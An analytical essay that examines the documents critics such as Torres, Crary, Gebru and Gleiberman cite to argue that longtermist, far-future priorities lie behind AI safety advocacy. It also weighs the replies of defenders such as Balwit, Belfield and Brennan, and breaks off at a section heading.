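# The evidence critics use to show longtermist priorities behind AI safety advocacy

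## What critics are trying to prove, and how a quotation can prove it

AI safety advocacy is public and policy work to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Advocates often say that the survival of people now alive is at stake. Some critics doubt that this is the real reason and argue that many advocates, and the donors who fund much of the work, care mainly about a far future with trillions of lives. The critics support this with quotations from a small set of documents, and much of the dispute is about what those quotations prove.

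The philosopher Émile Torres made the charge most plainly in June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) argued that many notable signatories do not mean by "extinction" what most readers mean, and would not mourn *Homo sapiens* if the right successors, probably digital ones, took its place. Torres did not accuse everyone who signed. Crary (2026) made a version of the same charge in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, against the companies that build AI as well as the people who warn about it.

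### The documents

Five groups of documents come up repeatedly.

- "Astronomical Waste" is an article on the lives lost through delay in settling space, which Bostrom (2003) published as a philosopher at Oxford University.
- Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, which he wrote as a doctoral student in philosophy, has a passage comparing the value of saving lives in rich and in poor countries.
- The best-known paper on strong longtermism is by two Oxford philosophers, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*; William MacAskill had earlier co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.
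- Several funders have published mandates, meaning statements of what their money is for, among them the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022.
- Holden Karnofsky wrote his essays on "the most important century" in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

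The same names recur because the institutions behind them were closely connected. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024), reports that the institute turned towards AI from 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The Centre for Effective Altruism, with MacAskill as president, shared its offices and later ran a joint project with it. Beckstead, Bostrom and MacAskill were three of the seven authors of a 2014 report on technological risks. The overlap in funding came later. Up to 2016 the institute relied mostly on grants from the Oxford Martin School and a reinsurance company. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill still described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation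 with AI risk as a key focus. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding, reports that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023 in what had been a "one-donor field". The overlap is therefore good evidence about the field's early years, but weaker evidence about the people in it now.

### The moral views

Longtermism has a mild and a demanding form. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define it roughly as the belief that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". (Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, so this is not just the movement's own wording.) They mean effects thousands or even millions of years away, whereas most people who appeal to the long term mean decades. Someone who holds this belief can consistently treat global poverty as a key priority too.

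Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is its effect on the far future, which starts at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. Their claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their claim about duty is that far-future effects matter most to what people ought to do. Both claims are compatible with being able to do a lot of good for people today. Greaves and MacAskill hold that we can, but that we can do many times more good for the far future.

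Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A tyranny that could never end might qualify, so an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. The definition also does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres is therefore right about how these philosophers use their terms, but that does not show whether the people who signed the 2023 statement used "extinction" in the same way.

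The remaining two views disagree about extinction itself. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so an extra happy life makes the world better. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose the last ten humans live on an island, each with 40 good years ahead. A disease might kill them all tomorrow, or they might live out their years and leave either no children or 1,000 descendants with 80 good years each.

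| Outcome | Good years, counting everyone | Good years for the ten islanders |
|---|---|---|
| All ten die tomorrow | 0 | 0 |
| They live on, without children | 400 | 400 |
| They live on, with 1,000 descendants | 80,400 | 400 |

A total utilitarian reads the middle column. Compared with the last outcome, the disease destroys 80,400 good years, and more than 99 per cent of them belong to people who would never be born. Someone with a person-affecting view reads the right-hand column: the disease destroys 400 good years, and childlessness, if the islanders do not mind it, destroys none. In an earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary explains the disagreement through what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding people to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Longtermists, she writes, reject it. (Greaves and MacAskill think that parts of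 their own case survive without that step.)

The disease is bad on both views, but they differ over how bad it is, and so over how much anyone should give up to prevent it. In the real world of 2003, some six billion people stood to lose an average of 40 years each. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian who expected none of them to live to see space settled should regard existential risk as very important but "not completely dominating".

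### What a quotation can be evidence of

A critic who quotes one of these documents may be trying to establish something about any of the following:

1. its author: whether that person believed the quoted claim, in that form, and still does;
2. the funders: whether the people with the money held the view and chose their grants by it;
3. people who work on AI safety: whether researchers and campaigners hold it;
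4. the public case for AI safety: whether the arguments that advocates put to voters and lawmakers depend on it.

The same quotation may pass one of these tests and fail another. A funder's mandate is nearly conclusive evidence of what the funder said it wanted, but much weaker evidence about the people who took the money, since a chemist with an army grant need not share the army's aims. It still counts for something, because funders can pick applicants who agree with them, and a critic would have to look at how they picked. A remark in a dissertation is evidence about the student who wrote it. To use it as evidence about a campaigner in 2026, a critic has to show that other people read the remark, agreed with it and act on it.

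Torres's article quotes Bostrom on remaking human nature, states that at least 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funding comes from the community that shares this worldview, attributes the worldview to many signatories of the public statement, and concludes that the statement "conceals a secret". Each step needs its own support. The 22-word statement does not mention future generations or space, and it compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which people fear for ordinary reasons. Torres argues that the ordinary reading is mistaken. Quoting Bostrom's books cannot settle whether Torres is right, because that depends on what the signatories think.

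### Inaccurate, stripped and untypical quotations

Some quotations get the words or the speaker wrong, and some paraphrases go beyond the source. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic, describes longtermism "in its most distilled form" as the view that one's highest ethical duty is to raise the odds of human survival and of colonising the Virgo supercluster of galaxies. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's definition includes neither the highest duty nor the supercluster, though strong longtermism comes closer to the first and the second appears in Bostrom's calculations. Attribution can also go wrong in smaller ways. Torres says that Elon Musk retweeted a tweet describing "Astronomical Waste" as "likely the most important paper ever written", while Crary says that Musk wrote those words himself, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to know what he believes.

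A word-for-word quotation can also mislead by leaving out the conditions attached to a claim. Suppose a critic reported that, according to Greaves and MacAskill, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". They wrote those words to describe what follows from the spirit of a person-affecting approach, in a passage about how far their argument depends on rejecting that approach. Without the first half of the sentence, two leading longtermists appear not to think human extinction would be bad in itself.

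Other quotations are accurate and keep their conditions but are still not typical. Torres quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. Torres includes Shiller's own description of this as a "speculative argument". But the quotation cannot show how many people who work on AI safety agree with Shiller. Critics would need a survey, or a fair sample of what such people write, to show that.

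These faults call for different checks, and defenders and critics sometimes misunderstand each other because they run different ones. Even if a sentence was quoted out of context, its author may still accept the idea, and a genuine quotation does not show that anyone else does. A quotation is representative if a reader of the whole text would come away with the same message or, where a critic uses it to represent a group, if a reader of a fair sample of that group's texts would.

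### Motive and soundness

Even if the critics were right about everybody's motives, that would not show the warnings are false, just as an insurance salesman with a selfish reason to call a householder's wiring dangerous may be right about the wiring. The argument for AI risk depends on claims about machines and the companies that build them: that developers may build systems more capable than people, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend, and that the result could be the death or subjugation of everyone. What the speaker hopes will happen in a million years has no bearing on whether those claims are true.

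Crary rightly remarks that money does not reliably indicate good ideas, though it does not reliably indicate bad ones either. Besides questioning motives, she argues that longtermism fails as a moral theory and that there is little reason to expect large language models to lead to general intelligence. Those arguments bear on whether the other side is right. Torres instead ends by telling readers to treat statements about extinction "with caution", which is advice about trust. Torres's article does not try to show that AI could not kill everyone.

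Motive still matters for priorities, because two people can agree on the danger and disagree about what to sacrifice to reduce it. Bostrom points out that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the people who will die of old age while the technology is delayed. A legislator who hears "slow down" has good reason to ask which view the speaker holds. Motive also matters for how people divide their attention between extinction and the harms AI already causes.

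How much this matters depends on the case. Torres accepts that the people being criticized would see an AI that killed everyone and then filled the universe with paperclips as a catastrophe, but objects that they would regret the successors who would never exist more than the people who died. That is an unattractive priority, if Torres is right about them, but a person who wants to stay alive and a person who wants a populous galaxy will both try to stop that AI. They would disagree about a gradual and peaceful replacement of humans by conscious digital beings, which Torres believes the second person would welcome.

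Advocates' motives matter most when people are deciding whether to trust a claim, especially one that outsiders cannot check. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that the AI safety community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that nobody can properly evaluate the claims without understanding this. The argument has some merit for forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they rely on expert judgement. They report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and add that people who chose to work on existential risk will probably give higher figures than others.

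One can test that suspicion by asking people who made no such choice. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks and another of 352 AI researchers, and the median estimate in both was 5 per cent. The surveys appeared ten years apart and used different wording for the question, so the match may be partly luck.

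## The critics' case: the documents reveal the real priorities

Critics of AI safety advocacy rarely rest their case on one quotation. Their better arguments combine several kinds of evidence, in steps that run roughly like this:

1. The texts that founded longtermism say openly that a vast future population, much of it in space and perhaps digital, matters more than almost anything happening now.
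2. The authors of those texts and their close colleagues went on to lead institutions and direct large sums of money.
3. People inside effective altruism knew that outsiders would find these aims strange, and they discussed how to present them.
4. So where texts written for insiders differ from texts written for the public, the insiders' texts are better evidence of what the movement wants.

The fourth step relies on the sensible rule that people are usually franker with colleagues than with strangers, and that an embarrassing admission is more believable than a slogan. A historian studying what a tobacco company believed about cancer, for example, would trust its internal memos over its advertisements.

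### What the founding texts say

Torres set out this part of the case in two 2021 essays. In *Against longtermism*, published in Aeon, Torres wrote as a former longtermist who had defended the general idea in a book four years earlier but now thought it quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, published in Current Affairs, examines longtermist texts. It starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, that climate change will not be an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres thinks Tallinn got this view from philosophy and uses a calculation to explain how.

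Bostrom calculated that 10²³ biological humans could exist if our descendants settled the Virgo supercluster. Just 0.00000000001 per cent of that number is 10 billion people. If all that counts is how many people benefit, then helping those 10 billion is better than lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty. Torres cites a similar calculation by Greaves and MacAskill, who write that even if only 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes this cut in risk, and concludes that they would have to toss a coin.

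The arithmetic is right, and Torres did not invent the figures. But the buttons turn a comparison of value into a prediction about what two people would do. Someone can think two outcomes are equally good and still feel obliged to rescue people who are already alive.

The same essay quotes Bostrom's line that priorities "one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but omits his opening words, "For standard utilitarians". It also quotes Beckstead's passage on rich and poor countries at length. The critics' claim about the founding texts does not depend on those two quotations, because Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill published arguments under their own names that the far future matters enormously.

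### From authors to institutions

These arguments matter much more because the people who made them became prominent. Torres points out that Beckstead went on to oversee tens of millions of dollars in funding for Bostrom's institute. Other critics look further back and ask whether the concern with poverty or the concern with the far future came first.

Critics have given two different accounts of whether longtermism or effective altruism (EA) came first. Crary's 2023 article, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, described longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism and a dramatic shift away from present suffering. In an April 2026 talk, she instead said that longtermism "comes before not after EA". In 1998 Bostrom co-founded an association for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend the limits of human nature, and in 2002 he coined the term "existential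 risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on advanced AI, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave their movement that name. Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Crary grants that early effective altruism was not about AI, but claims that it grew out of circles that were already discussing AI.

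The timing of the movement's interest in AI matters to the critics' argument. If the interest was there from the start, the early appeals for bed nets look more like a front than like sincere appeals from a poverty movement that later drifted towards AI. The best evidence for an early interest comes from *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023). Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and Bostrom helped to create its first logo. Beckstead co-founded its first American chapter in 2010. By 2011 his doctoral work centred on existential risk, yet in the media he presented himself as focused on global poverty, though he may have cared about both.

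Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres place longtermism in a much larger group of related movements. Their paper, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, has in its title the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and its promoters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because someone like Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that listing them all made the paper unmanageable.

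In the same conversation, Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier, an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine destroying humanity deserved top priority, because so many people would live in the future. She said she could ignore people who thought this way until their money was behind companies such as Anthropic. Her story is one recollection of a single private conversation, but it is evidence that someone in the movement was making the far-future case for AI work long before the subject was fashionable.

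Shared origins explain why the same names keep appearing, but they are weaker evidence of a shared aim today. The bundle includes both people who want to build advanced AI as fast as possible and people who fear it will kill everyone. Torres says the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think that outcome is. That difference is most of what matters to a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI.

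### What Elon Musk's praise can show

Crary's 2026 talk extends the critics' case from philosophers to the owners of AI companies. Her evidence includes a 2022 description of "Astronomical Waste" as "likely the most important paper ever written". She attributes those words to Musk himself, but Torres attributes them to a tweet that Musk shared, and an essay reposted by Ethical Psychology (2022) also reports only a retweet. Crary says that Musk reposted the announcement of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* later that year, calling it "a close match for my philosophy".

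If Musk did write every word, this would be good evidence about Musk, but it wouldn't show which of Bostrom's points he admired. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a companion to her main study, quotes the paper at length and shows that it makes two points. The first is that settling our supercluster one second sooner would bring about more than 10²⁹ extra human lives, which sounds like an argument for haste. The second is Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed. The first could appeal to the owner of a rocket company, and the second to a campaigner for a pause in AI development. Musk's conduct fits both. He gave millions to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and in 2023 he founded a company to build what he called "a good AGI".

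Crary's main use for the praise is more defensible. She is writing about philanthropy as a way of laundering reputations, and argues that longtermism lets AI companies present the race to build general intelligence as humanity's most important charitable project. She quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." Praise from Musk, a very rich man who builds AI, is relevant evidence of who finds the doctrine flattering. But it reveals little about the aims of AI safety campaigners, who have no control over who admires a paper someone else wrote.

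The talk moves too quickly from one group to the other. Crary says that "doomers", her word for people worried about existential risk from AI, take building general intelligence to outweigh concerns about justice and the environment. But her example of an extreme doomer, Yudkowsky, urges the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, so he is not helping to justify the companies' race. She also says that doomers often try to block regulation that is not about "safety". She supports this with a remark that racial justice and related issues are less "existentially serious" than machines taking over, but that remark only ranks two dangers and does not show anyone blocking a law.

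### Talk about how to present unpopular ideas

The evidence that insiders managed their message is stronger. Torres (2022) collected some of it in *Selling "longtermism"*, a Salon article published during the publicity for MacAskill's book. Torres notes that MacAskill chose a milder definition of longtermism partly because policymakers would like it. Torres also quotes a researcher at Bostrom's institute who advised members to help the movement grow by avoiding needless controversy, generally conforming to social norms, and winning over eloquent, high-status people early, so that newcomers first hear about the movement from someone they admire. The Centre for Effective Altruism also produced a guide for members approached by journalists.

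Much of this would suit any campaign, including the guide's advice that members be "calm and even-handed" and not oversell. Torres's example of digital people is more troubling. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in their paper that the Milky Way alone might hold 10⁴⁵ of them, but MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mentions digital minds only as possible workers and researchers. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill replied that he had really wanted to discuss the topic but hadn't had the space. Torres suspects that he feared the idea would sound "too crazy-weird", but openly calls this a guess. Whichever explanation is right, general readers got a tamer picture than academics did. Crary made a similar complaint in a note to her 2023 article, writing that MacAskill defends the weaker form of longtermism in public and the stronger in scholarship.

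Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, makes the boldest version of this charge. In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she concludes that the movement's founders "planned – from day one – to mislead donors and new members". Her evidence is a long series of quotations from members' forums. She draws on Gleiberman's work, which contains most of the same quotations, so the two should count as one body of evidence.

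Some of the quotations do not bear the weight that she puts on them. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation", but he began the sentence with a condition: if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously. Weiss-Blatt prints the condition the first time and drops it when she repeats the line in her conclusion. In the same message MacAskill said that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. She also reports that Oliver Habryka, who manages grants for long-term causes, wants the movement to keep supporting other causes only to preserve the public's perception of it. What Habryka wrote is that dropping them would "violate some implicit promises" to the outside world. A person can keep a promise without caring how it looks. (Gleiberman reads Habryka in the same way.)

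The claim "from day one" also requires evidence from before the movement's formal launch in February 2012. Only one of Weiss-Blatt's forum quotations is that early, and its author used a pseudonym. The quotation is still damaging, and Gleiberman presents it more carefully.

### Gleiberman's study

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing the movement online without posting. She collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. They include web pages, blog posts, grant announcements, tax forms, syllabuses and podcasts from more than 233 organisations and about 90 influential individuals. Of the texts she analysed, 1,197 come from three forums: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong, a discussion site for Yudkowsky's rationalist community, and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. Most of the material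 dates from 2006 to 2022. She also used web archives to find deleted pages and traced grants between organisations.

Gleiberman concluded that effective altruism has had two discourses from the beginning. The public-facing one was about giving to the global poor. The core one was about AI safety and existential risk. Leaders could run both at once, she argues, because the movement's favourite phrases are vague enough to have two meanings:

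| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value calculations from subjective estimates |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, disease and factory farming | Unsafe AI, unsafe biotechnology and technological stagnation |

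A recruit could therefore move from bed nets to AI while hearing the same vocabulary throughout. The Centre for Effective Altruism drew the recruit's path as a funnel, with a wide "audience" at the top and a small "core" at the bottom. In 2018 it said it was focusing mostly on turning contributors into core members.

Her best evidence is remarks in which insiders recommend the practice or admit to it. In 2011 a high-school student on Felicifia observed that a new careers organisation, later called 80,000 Hours, always talked about "lives saved". A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was "exactly the right thing" for the organisation's public face, while "hardcore members" could hear about existential risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, agreed that "we should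 be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that a fundraising organisation he had helped to run prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

In these documents, influential people explain in their own words why newcomers and donors should hear about one cause when they themselves think another matters more, so defenders cannot dismiss the documents as hostile paraphrase.

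Gleiberman also includes evidence that complicates the critics' case. The blogger Ozy Brennan told fellow members in 2017 to stop being clever and say which cause they thought best. Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer programme for teenagers, wrote that he agreed with the focus on the far future but was uneasy that outsiders heard so little about it. A 2019 guide warned local groups that mentioning only the popular causes might mislead people. Another member recalled joining because of the poverty charities and taking several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped". This evidence suggests that members were arguing about the movement's honesty more than carrying out an agreed plan.

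### What her sample can and cannot show

Gleiberman explains in a note how she chose what to read on the forums. She prioritized posts and comments by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had marked as recommended reading, debates about core ideas, and posts about outreach and communication. She also read the most popular posts each week and looked at unpopular ones. This is a reasonable way to learn what leaders thought and which views the community rewarded. It also suits the claim that influential people discussed a gap between the public message and their own priorities, which a handful of authentic examples is enough to prove.

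Seeking out posts about messaging is a poor way to find out what members in general believed, since most members never write such posts and many probably do not read them. Gleiberman accepts that members disagree and that some who are deeply involved still put poverty first. But her finding that the core cares about existential risk is partly true by definition, because she describes the most engaged members by their focus on that risk. She calls people who believe the public message and give to the poor "grassroots effective altruists" and contrasts them with "EAs" proper.

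The large number of texts can also mislead readers. Gleiberman counts her 4,836 texts by source, but she never reports how many support her reading, contradict it, or are irrelevant to it. She also gives no coding scheme (a list of themes with rules for deciding which texts contain them), so a second reader couldn't repeat the work. She says she let themes emerge as she compared new texts with old ones, which is normal in ethnography, and her reference list links to the sources so that readers can check each quotation. But the study is a well-documented argument from examples, and the examples would be about as strong if she had collected 500 texts.

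She did not interview anyone. She argues that interviews would have been less candid than the forums because the movement coaches its members in talking to outsiders and asks them to consult the Centre before they speak to journalists or researchers. She is probably right about some people, but it means she did not ask Vollmer whether his donors knew his priorities, or Alexander how long he thought the quiet should last.

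Gleiberman's own notes also give a reason to doubt the rule that insiders' texts are franker. She remarks that people on the forums perform effective altruism as well as discuss it. A young member who wants a job or a grant has a reason to sound more devoted to the far future on the EA Forum than he would at home. Gleiberman also deliberately stayed out of private channels. Unlike a tobacco company's memo, the writing she calls "inward-facing" was open to outsiders, though most did not read it, and she herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight".

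### One idea, two programmes

Much of what she found also has an innocent explanation. The movement's central idea, doing the most good, is broad enough to support very different priorities. Someone who thinks nobody can predictably influence the distant future may decide that malaria nets are the best option, while someone who thinks people can influence it, and that it matters most, may choose preventing extinction. They can end up in different programmes under the same name without anyone having planned to mislead anybody.

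This reply deals well with the double meanings. "Impartiality" does raise the question of whether people who live later count as much as people who live far away, and a philosopher who says yes is not redefining the word. But the reply does not account for Utilitymonster, Alexander or Vollmer, who had an answer and thought it wiser to show the public something else. The movement had two programmes because the idea is broad, but the public heard so much more about one of them partly because of tactics.

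Gleiberman says she has no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Sincere people can still mislead others by hiding an unpopular belief for the sake of a good cause. But Gleiberman differs from Weiss-Blatt, who adds that leaders used the switch to persuade people "to help them become rich".

### Which priority did the movement hide?

A bigger problem for the critics is that Gleiberman's evidence concerns a different concealment from the one they usually allege. In her account, the public heard about poverty while the core cared about AI safety. Critics accuse AI safety advocates of using talk of AI to hide a concern with the far future. Proof that some people once hid their interest in AI does not show that people who now discuss AI openly are hiding another motive. It does damage their credibility, because a group that once adjusted its message for the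 public may do so again.

Her closest evidence on the second kind of concealment is a 2022 debate over whether to speak of "longtermism" or "existential risk". Alexander favored "existential risk" because AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know, and people can understand that without any controversial philosophy. Neel Nanda, another influential member, made much the same argument. MacAskill replied that the movement should try a variety of messages "that we believe" and see which ones caught on. Gleiberman infers that the philosophy was never the point, and that leaders pick whatever wording gets the results they want. That is a fair suspicion about MacAskill's reply. But Alexander and Nanda thought the danger was near and the far future was unnecessary to the case, so they were not proposing to hide the far future behind a danger they didn't believe in.

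In her companion paper, Gleiberman calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She cites a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, a transhumanist who wanted his movement to shed its libertarian image. Hughes advised transhumanists to accept government action to make their technologies safe, effective and fairly shared, because this would win public support. On her reading, Bostrom and others then shifted from promoting new technologies to warning about their risks, while still wanting the technologies. The document is good evidence that one transhumanist saw the appeal of safety as a message, but it doesn't show whether those who later warned about AI were following his advice or had become frightened. Her reading also fits poorly with campaigners who ask for a halt to AI research, since a halt would work against getting the technology built.

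### Which critics use which documents

The critics do not all draw on the same evidence. Some rely on the five groups of documents, and others hardly touch them.

| Text | What it takes from the five groups | Main other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current Affairs (Torres, 2021) | "Astronomical Waste"; Beckstead's passage; Greaves and MacAskill | Other work by Bostrom; interviews with donors |
| Torres in Salon (2022) | Greaves and MacAskill, for the number of digital people | Forum posts on image and growth |
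| *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) | Beckstead's passage, with his later note; Greaves and MacAskill; reports of funders' grants | Books by Ord and MacAskill |
| Crary's talk (2026) | "Astronomical Waste" | Musk's praise; the history of transhumanism |
| Gleiberman's main study (2023) | Beckstead's dissertation as a founding text; a line from Karnofsky on the most important century; funders' grants | Forum posts and organisations' web pages |
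| Gleiberman's companion paper (2023) | "Astronomical Waste"; the Future Fund's list of projects | Transhumanist writings |
| Techdirt (Weiss-Blatt) | No quotation from any of the five | Forum posts, mostly also in Gleiberman |

Critics use Karnofsky's essays least. Gleiberman quotes his admission that his view has "a wacky, sci-fi feel", and Crary does not use the essays in either of her texts. The table also shows that the critics' argument relies on two kinds of evidence. "Astronomical Waste", Beckstead's dissertation and the paper on strong longtermism are evidence of what a few authors believed, while nearly all the evidence that anybody managed the public message comes from forum posts. Even if a defender showed that critics had quoted every passage in the famous documents out of context, the defender would still have to answer Alexander's remark about keeping quiet.

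## The defenders' case: the quotations are selective or out of date

Most of the detailed replies to Torres come from people who belong to the movement Torres criticizes or worked at its institutions. Avital Balwit was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when she answered Torres's two 2021 essays. Belfield's earlier *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) addressed a short book by Torres. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded and where Torres had been a visitor for some months. Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, challenged the acronym that Torres and Gebru had popularized.

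Torres objected that Balwit was defending her boss. This is true, and it is a good reason to check Balwit's quotations against the originals, which are public.

### Four complaints

The replies overlap, but they contain four separate complaints:

1. Critics cut a condition that the author attached to a claim.
2. Critics read a thought experiment as policy advice.
3. Critics make one author speak for a varied movement.
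4. Critics use old texts where newer ones say something different.

Balwit's best-known example of selective quotation is the omission of the condition "For standard utilitarians" from Bostrom's line about priorities. Her example about the mathematician Olle Häggström is weaker. Torres quoted him worrying about what politicians might do if they took Bostrom's arithmetic literally. Balwit says this makes Häggström look like an opponent of longtermism when he supports it, but she acknowledges in her reply that Torres told readers Häggström otherwise speaks favourably of it.

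Defenders also object that critics treat thought experiments as advice. Moral philosophers invent extreme cases to find out where a principle breaks down, and readers usually understand that the results are not recommendations. Balwit jokes that otherwise people would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Brennan points out that ethicists argue about whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and cites studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel which found that ethicists mostly ignore such conclusions in their own lives. Longtermists regard some of the results as paradoxes, such as "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Beckstead co-wrote a paper on that problem. People who worry about AI rarely need arguments of this kind, because they expect powerful AI soon and think the danger is large.

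Brennan then concedes that effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of the conclusions of moral philosophy, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past some point, for example when it would justify committing genocide for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop. The complaint therefore answers a critic who presents Bostrom's arithmetic as somebody's plan, but it does not show that the arithmetic is harmless.

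Balwit reports that the longtermists she has met include leftists, libertarians, Christians, Jews, utilitarians and opponents of utilitarianism. She says she is not a utilitarian herself, and that in her experience transhumanism is a fringe view among longtermists. This is one insider's impression, but Belfield provides a concrete example of disagreement within the movement. Bostrom had explored near-total surveillance as a way to stop individuals from misusing advanced technology. Belfield rejects the idea because existential risks so far have come largely from state militaries and big companies, so watching everybody would do little good.

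Brennan distinguishes more usefully between what people believe and what their conversations take for granted. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will do much to determine the future. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, including their support for elections. Brennan thinks the acronym helps outsiders see such shared assumptions, but that Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. For example, an effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism.

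The variety has limits. In a comment on Belfield's response, the co-director of the Cambridge centre strongly criticised Torres's methods but accepted that a field that began in elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area would probably miss important values.

Belfield relies most on the complaint that the quoted texts are out of date. He says that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", and that the younger Bostrom was perhaps too fond of a contrarian way of arguing. But he argues that longtermists, above all Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, have since rebuilt the view.

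| Subject | What Torres criticises in Bostrom | Belfield's account of the newer case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral basis | Total utilitarianism | Many traditions, including virtue ethics and obligations to the past |
| Future people | Vast numbers of simulated people | Trillions of people, even if nobody ever leaves Earth |
| Cuts in risk | Minuscule | Perhaps 1 to 10 per cent, from a total risk that Ord puts at one in six this century |
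| What counts as failure | Never reaching technological maturity | Losing the chance to decide, after long reflection, what humanity should become |

The last row matters for Torres's complaint that, under the longtermist definition, people who gave up dangerous technology and lived happily in small green communities until the end of the Earth would have suffered an existential catastrophe. On Belfield's reading of Ord, they would not necessarily have suffered one if they chose this life after reflection.

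Belfield extends his defence to Greaves and MacAskill, where it is less convincing. Their 2021 paper still places enormous value on tiny cuts in risk and still counts digital people. Although it also draws on more cautious assumptions, critics who quote it are not relying on a view longtermists have abandoned.

### "A giant massacre for man"

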